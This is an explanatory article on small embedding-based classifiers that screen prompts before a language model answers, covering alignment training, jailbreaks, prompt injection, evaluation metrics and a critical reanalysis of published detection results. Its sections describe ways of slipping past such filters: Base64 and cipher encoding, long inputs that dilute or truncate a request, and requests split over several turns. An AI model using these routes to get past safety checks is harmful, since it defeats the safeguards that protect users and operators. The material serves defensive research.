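# Lightweight classifiers over prompt embeddings as a first safety check alongside alignment training

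## Alignment training and the case for screening prompts first

A lightweight classifier over prompt embeddings is a small program that checks a user's prompt before a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answers it. First, an encoder, which is a fairly small language model, turns the prompt into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A classifier then turns the embedding into a harm score, and the system blocks or flags the prompt if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

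Most of the models behind such a check already refuse many harmful requests on their own. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, lists two main techniques that providers use against problematic requests: training the model not to answer and filtering its input or output with separate software. It is still unclear how much the filters that need the least compute add to the training.

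### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, its first training stage, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly, including dangerous text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. With only pretraining, Llama gave harmful answers to 69% of them and Gemma to 85%. For the versions with alignment training, the rates were 0% and 2%.

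Alignment training means any training that changes the weights of the target model (the one that answers the user) so that it refuses harmful requests and follows its developer's rules. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization as the usual methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. When a prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. For a prompt x and a written answer y, training makes y more probable by lowering the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. For a harmful prompt, the sum is larger when the model gives the refusal a lower probability.

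Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of answers instead of on example answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the steps using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The target model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training adjusts the target model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the human raters preferred a refusal over a bomb recipe, refusals score well and become more common. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

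Developers usually supplement alignment training with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that almost all state-of-the-art models receive this training. It also describes the process as a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

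### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user writes a prompt to make an aligned model do what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction or role-play. Others put it into code or a rare language, or attach text generated by an optimization program.

A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override the ones a model was given. It is often hidden in outside text, so the user may be innocent. Rescorla's example is an email that causes an AI assistant to leak the user's other emails when it summarizes the message. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that detecting injections and training models to prioritize genuine instructions are both attempts to impose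 a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one.

Alignment training has made both kinds of attack harder without stopping them. In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the same international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a model can resist most individual prompts and still be vulnerable to repeated attempts.

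### Where a check can sit

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) divides the defences that operate while a model is in use into those applied before the model, during its computation, or to its output.

A front-line classifier checks only the prompt, before the model answers, so the operator spends no compute answering blocked prompts. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) calls prompt-level defences the first line of defence, and adds that they do not depend on any particular target model, so operators can update them as attacks change. But some prompts don't contain enough information to show whether the request is harmful. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national biothreat response strategies, which could come from someone planning a defence or someone planning an attack.

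A check inside the model uses its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. This check is usually an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. The probe needs almost no extra computation to obtain a representation of the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals and works only with that model.

An output check examines what the model actually wrote, which is the most direct evidence of harm, no matter how well the prompt was disguised. But the operator has to spend compute generating the answer first, and then either hold it back from the user or cut it off partway. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes a system that screens the prompt with pattern rules and embedding comparisons, then has OpenAI's GPT-4o review each answer before the user gets it.

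All of these checks depend on the operator controlling the machine that runs the model, so front-line classifiers are useful for protecting hosted services. As Rescorla points out, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off and undo much of the alignment training with further training.

### From keyword rules to embeddings

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) write in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that defences against jailbreaks have developed in the same order as older security tools, from string matching and keyword patterns to rules of thumb and then machine learning. Keyword rules are fast, but a small change of wording defeats them. One rule of thumb was to measure how improbable a prompt is under a language model, which catches machine-generated gibberish but does little against jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

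The next step was to fine-tune language models as guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the research model WildGuard. They handle rewording much better than keyword filters do, but Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) object in *Reflex-Guard* that each must run a large model on every request.

In 2024 two groups tried a method that needs less computation, training classical machine-learning classifiers on embeddings from ready-made encoders built for general uses such as search. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 distinct prompts, about 24% of them malicious, and tested three encoders with logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. To their knowledge, it was the first study of its kind. Galinkin and Sablotny, at the chip company NVIDIA, released a paper that December using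 four encoders and about 17,000 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. Both pairs reported better results than the open-source detectors they compared against, at least on test prompts from their own collections.

This early work uses the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. Ayub and Majumdar write about prompt injection throughout, but one of their source datasets is a list of ChatGPT jailbreaks. A score for "injection detection" in one paper may or may not measure much the same thing as a score for "jailbreak detection" in another.

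### The argument for two layers

One reason to put a small classifier in front of an aligned model is that the model is hard to change. Slater notes that alignment is stored in the weights, so updating it requires retraining, and it does not transfer from one model to another. *GUARD-SLM* adds that RLHF needs costly human annotation and may fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks, while fine-tuning on safety data can make a model refuse too much. *SafeThinker* (2026) also objects to the cost.

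A front-line classifier is much smaller than a language model, which makes it easier to replace. The encoder that Ahmed and colleagues use has 33 million parameters, while the language models they compare it with have 7 to 70 billion. They trained their classifiers on 26,000 prompts. When a new attack appears, the operator can add examples of it and retrain the classifier without changing the target model.

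Galinkin and Sablotny argue from theory that external controls deserve more emphasis. They cite 2023 work by Wolf and colleagues on the limits of alignment training, which they read as showing that some prompt can always elicit the unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar position through a more practical argument, which they call defence-in-depth: every layer of protection misses some threats, and harm occurs only when a threat gets past all of them.

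How much protection the classifier adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks that beat the model. The share of attacks that get through both layers equals the share that beat the model multiplied by the share of those that the classifier misses. Suppose that 10% of attacks beat the model and that the classifier misses 10% of all attacks. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through. If the classifier misses exactly the attacks that beat the model, 10% get through, the same as with no classifier. The relevant figure is therefore the classifier's detection rate on prompts that already beat the target model. The 2024 papers and Ahmed and colleagues instead report detection rates on harmful prompts in general.

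The classifier may fail on different prompts than the aligned model does, because it is trained on different data. It also doesn't generate a reply, so an attack that works by steering the model's opening words can't work on it in the same way.

That kind of attack matters because of a weakness known as shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues use the term to mean that alignment training changed mainly the first few tokens of the target model's answers, enough to produce an opening refusal, and left the rest much as it was. By "deep" alignment, they mean that a model can recover even after an answer has started badly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the words in the same way, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) looks for the cause in how models generate text, with each token continuing from the ones before. "Shallow" has a different meaning for classifiers, where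 it describes a model with few or no hidden layers, such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees. A shallow classifier doesn't repair shallow alignment, because it leaves the target model's weights unchanged, but at best it stops some of the prompts that would have exploited the weakness.

### The case against

Sceptics can argue that a harmful request disguised as an ordinary research question may get past both the target model and the classifier for the same reason, because most of its words are harmless. The classifier also has far less capacity to detect the disguise.

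Another concern is that a classifier learns from attacks somebody has already collected, which may differ from the prompts it meets later. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that lightweight classifiers nearly matched fine-tuned language models on familiar jailbreaks but failed on unfamiliar ones, which they scored as harmless with high confidence. Those classifiers worked from word counts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to embeddings, but it shows how a filter can fail without any outward sign. Attackers can also adapt to the filter. Galinkin and Sablotny, who favour external controls, cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that adaptive attacks had broken every proposed defence that had been evaluated. Galinkin and Sablotny note, however, that nobody had yet done as thorough an analysis for language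 models.

Stacking two layers at best multiplies their miss rates, but their false alarms add up, because a harmless request fails if either layer rejects it. If the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless prompts and the model wrongly refuses 2%, between 5% and 7% of harmless requests go unanswered. Ahmed and colleagues report a false alarm rate of about 5% for one version of their classifier at its default threshold. Larger guard models do not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. When Slater tested Llama Guard 4 on 520 harmless prompts, it flagged 224 (43%).

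### Measuring a classifier

This field commonly uses five measures, four of which are calculated from a single table of counts. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier screens 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones, and flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is 90 of 135, or 67%. A third of the flagged prompts are harmless, even though the false positive rate sounds low, because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Precision drops further as harmful prompts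 get rarer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example it is 0.77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. Like precision, F1 depends on the mix of prompts, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful prompts are not directly comparable.

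All four of these numbers change when the operator moves the threshold. The fifth, AUC, does not, because it covers every threshold. AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even with a high AUC, the operator still has to find a threshold that works.

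## How a prompt is turned into a harm score

Reflex-Guard, which Ahmed and colleagues published in August 2026, is a typical front-line classifier. Suppose a user sends it the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", which could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own shed. The system cleans up the text and splits it into tokens. The encoder then turns the tokens into 384 numbers, and the classifier turns those into a harm score. By default, Reflex-Guard blocks prompts that score 0.25 or more.

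### Cleaning up the text

An encoder can represent the meaning of a text only if the text resembles the encoder's training data. Some attackers therefore write harmful requests in a form that the target model can decode but the encoder can't, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Base64 prompts get embeddings close to those of harmless prompts. Reflex-Guard looks for encoded passages, decodes them and puts the word "DECODED" in front of the result.

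In a test on 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, adding the decoding step raised the share that the classifier flagged from 7% to 100% and the mean harm score from 0.09 to 0.63. The gain is so large because the decoder targets the encoding used in the test. It would not help with a different encoding.

It can also be hard to tell which text needs decoding. The rule printed in the Reflex-Guard paper matches any four characters in a row from the Base64 alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters, so "pick" and "lock" would both match. The actual software is presumably stricter, or it would try to decode nearly every English prompt. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) gives a safer rule that requires a minimum length, a large enough share of characters from the alphabet, and successful decoding.

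*DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a layer for disguised prompts that translates Zulu into English and undoes Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The layer tries all 25 shifts and keeps the version that looks most like English. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, cleans up disguises in single characters by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets, stripping accents, deleting invisible characters and collapsing repeated spaces. This worked best on incoming text only, because cleaning the training data as well removed disguised examples that the detector could have learned from. The same might be true of a safety classifier, though I know of no test among these systems. Stripping accents would also damage prompts in many languages.

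When Reflex-Guard finds the machine-generated noise that some jailbreaks attach to a request, it leaves the noise in place because it is useful evidence of an attack. It also detects phrases that present a request as research or education, but doesn't block a prompt for those alone, because honest users write them too.

### From tokens to a score

Reflex-Guard puts the label "query:" in front of the cleaned prompt. A tokenizer, a program that splits text into units from the encoder's vocabulary, then divides the lock-picking prompt into nine tokens (seven words and two punctuation marks) and adds a marker at each end. The encoder gives each of these eleven tokens a vector, a list of 384 numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "pick" ends up with a different vector here than in "pick a colour".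 The output is eleven vectors, or 4,224 numbers.

A classifier needs an input of the same size for every prompt, so the system has to combine the token vectors into one, a step called pooling. The Reflex-Guard paper gives the formula for an average. For n token vectors h₁ to hₙ, the pooled vector is

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) ÷ n.

The system then divides e by its length, ‖e‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The resulting vector x has length one, so prompts' vectors differ only in direction. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

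Logistic regression, the simplest of Reflex-Guard's classifiers, has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant called the bias. For weights w and bias b, the weighted sum is z = w·x + b, and the sigmoid function converts it to a score:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is now the constant 2.718….

A large positive z gives a score near 1 and a large negative z gives a score near 0. A small example of the whole calculation uses two tokens with vectors (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1), weights of (−3, 3, 1.5) and a bias of −1.

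| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the token vectors | ((2+0)÷2, (1+3)÷2, (3+1)÷2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Find the length | √(1² + 2² + 2²) | 3 |
| Scale to length one | (1, 2, 2) ÷ 3 | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| Apply weights and bias | −3×1/3 + 3×2/3 + 1.5×2/3 − 1 | 1 |
| Convert to a score | 1 ÷ (1 + 2.718⁻¹) | 0.73 |

A score of 0.73 is above the default threshold, so the system would block this prompt.

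Reflex-Guard may not actually pool by averaging. Its encoder comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In *bge-base-en-v1.5*, the documentation for a larger encoder in the same family, BAAI tells users to keep only the vector of the opening marker, known as the CLS token. The settings file in *bge-small-en-v1.5*, the exact encoder in Reflex-Guard, also turns CLS pooling on and averaging off. If Ahmed and colleagues loaded the encoder with its standard settings, as their code suggests, their averaging formula doesn't describe what their system computed. The "query:" label doesn't come from BAAI's instructions either.

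These details matter little if the operator handles them the same way in training and in use, but mixing the two methods is a mistake. In the toy example, if the first token vector stood for the CLS token, the score would be 0.35 instead of 0.73. Cloudflare's *bge-small-en-v1.5*, the documentation for a hosted version of the encoder, lists both methods and warns that their embeddings are not compatible. The hosted version uses averaging by default, so an operator who trained a classifier on BAAI's version and then switched to Cloudflare's could get wrong scores without any error message.

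### Training the classifier

To train a classifier, the developers run every training prompt through the encoder once and store the results. For Reflex-Guard, this produces a table with 26,000 rows and 384 columns, plus a label for each row, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The encoder is frozen (its weights don't change), so developers can try many classifiers on the same table. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven, which they call an ensemble, although the operator picks one to use.

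Logistic regression learns only 385 numbers here: 384 weights and the bias. Training lowers the average loss, which is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a wrong score near 0 or 1 raises the average much more than a wrong score near 0.5. If the toy prompt is harmful, its score of 0.73 is 0.27 below the target of 1, so one training step might add 0.27 times the prompt's vector to the weights and 0.27 to the bias. That would raise the prompt's score to 0.82.

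The boundary between flagged and unflagged prompts is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Since all the vectors have length one, logistic regression flags every prompt whose vector lies within a certain angle of one direction. In the toy example, with a threshold of 0.5, the angle is about 77 degrees. Changing the threshold widens or narrows the angle but doesn't change the direction. A flat boundary can separate far more patterns in 384 dimensions than in three, and logistic regression performed nearly as well as the best of the seven classifiers in Reflex-Guard's tests.

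A decision tree classifies a prompt by applying yes-or-no tests to single numbers in its embedding, such as whether the 17th number is above 0.04. Training selects the tests that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. The resulting boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles, like a staircase. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees (500 in Reflex-Guard), each trained on a random sample of the prompts, with tests selected from random subsets of the numbers. Trees can mark out several separate harmful regions, which logistic regression can't. But the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no clear meaning, and a tree needs many tests to approximate a slanted boundary.

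Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but training adds them one at a time, each fitted to correct the remaining errors. Reflex-Guard's XGBoost version adds 250 trees with at most four questions on any path, and it counts only a twentieth of each tree's correction so that no single tree dominates. The sigmoid function turns the total into a score. Two of the other classifiers, LightGBM and HistGradientBoosting, are faster implementations of the same idea. AdaBoost is an older, related method that gives more weight to prompts that earlier trees got wrong.

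A small neural network puts a hidden layer between the embedding and the score. Each unit in that layer takes its own weighted sum and applies a simple non-linear function to it, so the network's decision boundary can curve. Training works as in logistic regression, with corrections passed back through both layers. Reflex-Guard doesn't include such a network. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, average the scores of three networks they call shallow, but these process the tokens in sequence instead of taking a finished embedding. Together, the three have about 47 million parameters, more than Reflex-Guard's entire encoder.

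Nearest-neighbour lookup needs no training beyond storing the table. For each new prompt, the system finds the most similar stored prompts, and the score is the share of them that are harmful. Reflex-Guard looks up five. If they count equally, the score is always a multiple of 0.2, and two harmful neighbours are enough to block a prompt at the default threshold. The boundary between harmful and harmless prompts can take almost any shape, so a few mislabelled examples can distort it. The operator also has to keep about ten million numbers in memory.

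Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, replace the stored prompts with a few averages. They group the harmful and the harmless training prompts into clusters and keep the centre of each cluster, which they call a prototype. For a new prompt, they measure the distance d to the nearest prototype of each class, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity. The score is

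p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(d_harmless − d_harmful) ÷ T)),

where the constant T sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference in distance. For the toy prompt, a harmful prototype at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a harmless one at (1, 0, 0) give distances of 0.07 and 0.67. With T at 0.5, the score is 0.77. Using the same encoder, this method stayed within 0.017 of logistic regression's AUC on all four of the authors' benchmarks, and it needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples.

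### Where the vector comes from

If such different classifiers perform about equally well on the same vectors, the choice of vector probably matters more than the choice of classifier.

A general-purpose encoder like Reflex-Guard's is the easiest source of embeddings. BAAI trained its encoders first to reconstruct text and then on a very large number of text pairs, so that related texts get similar vectors. The encoders are mainly used for search, where it helps if a question about making a poison and a question about treating poisoning have similar vectors, because both concern the same topic, but a safety classifier has to tell the two apart. BAAI warns that its encoders' similarity scores mostly fall between 0.6 and 1, even for unrelated sentences, so the classifier may have to rely on fairly small differences.

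The alternative is to fine-tune the encoder for safety before freezing it. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, did this with Sentence-BERT, a method for training encoders to compare sentences. Their encoder has 67 million parameters, and they had 8,637 labelled training prompts. They trained on triplets: an anchor prompt A, a prompt P with the same label and a prompt N with a different one. In one version, the loss for a triplet is

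max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If P is 0.4 away from A and N is 0.9 away, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls P closer and pushes N away until N is at least 1 further from A than P is. The authors then trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side) or a small neural network on the finished embeddings.

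The tests suggest that many of the design choices described above have little effect. Accuracy was 87.6% with averaging, 86.9% with CLS pooling and 88.0% with max pooling, which takes the largest value in each position. The gap between the best and worst of these is about eleven prompts in a test set of 1,037. Scaling the embeddings to length one changed accuracy by 0.1 points. The amount of fine-tuning data mattered more: accuracy rose from 83.9% with a fifth of the data to 87.8% with all of it.

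Qiu and Li found that fine-tuning their encoder raised the prototype method's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. Other classifiers may benefit less. Logistic regression, for example, can learn to ignore the parts of an embedding unrelated to harm, whereas a plain distance includes all of them.

A developer can take the prompt's vector from a language model's hidden states instead of from an encoder. Hidden states are the vectors the model computes for each token in each layer. Developers usually choose the last token's vector, because each vector in these models depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) call their version layer-enhanced classification. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of several models and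 found that middle layers usually worked better than the last. Their classifiers have between 769 and 4,097 parameters and typically beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at the same task after training on fewer than 100 examples.

That comparison needs some caution because all the harmful prompts in the content safety test came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising the source. The paper describes the classifier as logistic regression, but the experiments used RidgeClassifier, which fits a linear boundary without producing probabilities. An operator who wanted a harm score between 0 and 1 would have to add a conversion step.

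The Hidden State Filter (*HSF*; Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the target model's final layer, but joins the vectors of up to eight closing tokens and feeds them to a small neural network. One family of jailbreaks built on fictional scenarios succeeded against Meta's Llama 2 60% of the time when the filter used six tokens, 0% with seven and 66% with eight. *HSF* uses seven for its main results. Because seven worked so much better than six or eight on these jailbreaks, that setting may not hold up on other attacks.

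*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) combines two kinds of signal. The first is how far each layer's last-token vector points along a refusal direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The second comes from support vector machines with curved boundaries, trained on eight token positions in every layer, of which the method keeps the most accurate. A random forest of 50 trees turns these measurements into a score. On a small Qwen model, replacing the curved boundaries with flat ones raised the success rate of requests for malware from 4% to 61%. On Google's Gemma 3 12B, the flat version did slightly better, so whether the boundary's shape matters seems to depend on the model.

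Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, compute the mean hidden state μ of each class in every layer and measure how far a new prompt's hidden state h is from it. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ describes how the hidden states normally vary. A difference counts for less in a direction where prompts vary a lot anyway. A weighted sum over a few selected layers gives the final score. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and only the last layer, this distance gave an average F1 of 86.3, against 77.2 for ordinary distance, and using several layers raised it to 88.3 (on a scale of 100). The best layers were in the middle of one model and near the end of another, so developers have to search for them again for each model.

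| Source of the vector | Access to the target model | Extra computation per prompt | If the target model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose encoder | None | One pass through a small model (33 million parameters in Reflex-Guard) | Keep the classifier |
| Encoder fine-tuned for safety | None | One pass through a small model (67 million parameters for Zheng and colleagues) | Keep the classifier |
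| Target model's hidden states | Internal activations | Very little beyond processing the prompt | Retrain the classifier |
| Hidden states of a separate, shortened language model | None | One pass through the remaining layers (320 million parameters for half of Qwen 2.5 0.5B) | Keep the classifier |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues put the extra computation for classifying the target model's hidden states at less than 0.001% of what the model needs to process the prompt. But the model must process the prompt first, so the operator uses that computation even when the system blocks the request. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of this type that also handles images, likewise needs one pass through the model before it can classify the input. An operator who rents the target model through a provider's interface usually has no access to its hidden states.

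Hidden states, unlike embeddings from a separate encoder, also depend on the alignment training that the classifier is meant to back up. In plots by Qian and colleagues, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups in three models with alignment training but not in a fourth model without it.

### What the vector leaves out

Reflex-Guard's encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words. The standard setup cuts off anything beyond that limit, as Zheng and colleagues note for their own system. The classifier then scores only the beginning of a longer prompt, while the target model receives all of it. Neves and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model, missed every attack of a type that spreads its instructions through a long input.

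Some encoders accept much longer prompts. BAAI's newer bge-m3 and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 both have a limit of 8,192 tokens. Another solution is to split a long prompt into chunks and score each one, as *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* proposes. An operator could then block the prompt if any chunk reaches the threshold, but each additional chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 8,192 tokens makes 16 chunks of 512. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, independently of each other, it would flag about 15% of harmless prompts of that length. Splitting can also separate two passages that are harmful only in combination.

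A higher limit doesn't stop pooling from diluting a short harmful request. If 20 tokens in a 500-token prompt express the request, they make up 4% of the average. The real effect is less severe because the encoder's layers spread information between tokens before the averaging, but a long harmless text can still outweigh a short harmful one. Ahmed and colleagues consider averaging an advantage because it also dilutes the noise that some jailbreaks attach to a request. Pooling also discards the arrangement of the token vectors. In the toy example, the vectors (2, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4) would also average to (1, 2, 2) and get the same score of 0.73.

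Finally, a classifier that gets only the latest message can miss a harmful request that a user spreads over several messages that each look harmless. The evaluation of Reflex-Guard doesn't cover such attacks. Qiu and Li replayed multi-turn conversations and found that scoring everything the user had written so far was more accurate than scoring each new message alone. However, this makes the input longer with every message, so a long conversation can again exceed the encoder's limit.

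Whether a prompt is harmful can also depend on the developer's instructions to the target model. A request to discuss politics is normal for a general assistant but might be an attempt to override the rules of a bank's customer service bot. For this reason, Sawtell and colleagues tested injection detection on pairs of developer instructions and user prompts. The target model already processes the instructions and earlier messages, so its hidden states can reflect both, whereas a separate encoder has only the text that the operator passes to it.

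## Detection results when tests resemble the training data

The easiest test for a classifier uses prompts from the same collections as its training data. Developers usually create this test by setting aside a random share of their prompts before training. Three studies from 2024 and one from 2026 report results from roughly this kind of test for classifiers that work on embeddings.

| Study | Prompts | Encoder | Best classifier | Main score |
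|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayub and Majumdar | 467,057 (24% malicious) | Three general-purpose encoders | Random forest | Precision and recall 0.867, AUC 0.764 |
| Galinkin and Sablotny | 17,085 (9% jailbreaks) | Four general-purpose encoders | Random forest | F1 0.833 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9,674 (63% unsafe) | One encoder fine-tuned for safety | Small neural network | F1 0.89 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 30,568 (51% harmful) | One general-purpose encoder | Gradient-boosted trees | F1 0.955 |

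The table doesn't rank the four systems, because the share of harmful prompts differs widely between the studies. Most of the scores also don't mean what they seem to mean.

### Averages that hide missed attacks

Ayub and Majumdar had by far the most data. They combined six public collections, one of which supplied 97% of the prompts before they removed duplicates. They held out a random 20%, about 93,000 prompts, for testing. Of their nine combinations of classifier and embedding model, the best was a random forest on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with precision and recall of about 0.867 and an AUC of 0.764.

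Those three figures can't all describe how well the forest detects malicious prompts. With this mix of prompts, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.867 would flag 86.7% of the malicious prompts and about 4% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, so recall would stay at 0.867 or higher as the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 4% to 100%. The AUC would be at least 0.96 × 0.867, or about 0.83.

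The figures do fit together if Ayub and Majumdar averaged precision and recall over both classes, weighted by class size, and calculated the AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Averaged this way, recall is simply the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right, which the text of the paper gives as 0.870. The AUC becomes the average of r, the share of malicious prompts flagged, and s, the share of harmless prompts let through:

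0.235r + 0.765s = 0.870

(r + s) ÷ 2 = 0.764

The solution is r = 0.56 and s = 0.96, which also implies an average precision of 0.866, almost exactly the reported figure. So the forest probably caught only 56% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. A program that called every prompt harmless would have had an average recall of 0.765.

The same paper compares the forest with four open-source detectors, but the detectors' scores seem to describe only the harmless class. For example, deepset's deberta-v3-base-injection has a precision of 0.762, a recall of 0.988 and an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than chance. Malicious prompts make up only 24% of the test, so a detector performing at chance couldn't reach that precision on them, though it could on harmless prompts by letting nearly everything through. The forest's narrow lead in F1 (0.868 against 0.860) therefore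 comes from comparing two different quantities. Its lead in AUC is more reliable, since the best of the four detectors reached only 0.594.

Galinkin and Sablotny tested a detector with the same name and found that it flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in their test set. The two test sets differ, but one of the teams may also have read the detector's labels backwards.

The F1 of 0.89 that Zheng and colleagues report also looks like an average over both classes, which in their case makes the result look slightly worse. Their best classifier was right on 88.8% of 1,037 test prompts, 636 of them unsafe, so F1 for the unsafe prompts alone would be between 0.90 and 0.92.

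### Test prompts the classifier had probably seen

Galinkin and Sablotny tested their classifiers on three sets of prompts. On a held-out fifth of their own data, the best one, a random forest using embeddings from Snowflake's encoder, missed 22% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.833. Its F1 was 0.960 on JailbreakHub, a public collection they considered the most realistic of the three, and 0.283 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations with a chatbot.

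The score of 0.960 is probably not a result on new prompts. JailbreakHub comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites. Galinkin and Sablotny credit the largest part of their training data to the same paper. The final collection has 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, and an earlier version from May 2023 had 6,387, including 666 jailbreaks. The error rates in the JailbreakHub test exactly match the prompt counts of the earlier version. For example, the Snowflake forest's miss rate of 4.35% is 29 out of 666 jailbreaks.

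A smaller part of the training data, a jailbreak dataset from Hugging Face, also contains 666 jailbreaks. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), that dataset takes its jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection too. When Galinkin and Sablotny removed duplicates from their combined data, the number of jailbreaks fell from 2,197 to 1,580, which suggests the two sources were largely the same.

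The forest's miss rate is also about what one would expect if it had been trained on most of the test prompts. Suppose all the JailbreakHub jailbreaks were in the combined data and 80% of them ended up in the training set. If the forest detected all of those and missed 21.9% of the others, as it did in the held-out test, it would miss 4.4% overall, close to the actual 4.35%.

The results for a second random forest, trained on embeddings from NVIDIA's NVE5 encoder, don't fit this explanation. It flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub but only 0.9% in the held-out test. That would be strange if it had trained on most of the JailbreakHub prompts, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. Still, for the Snowflake forest's performance on unseen prompts from familiar sources, 0.833 is a much safer estimate than 0.960. Neves and colleagues repeat the 0.960 as a benchmark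 result and compare it with 0.303 for Meta's PromptGuard "under the same conditions", which is misleading if only one of the two had trained on the test prompts.

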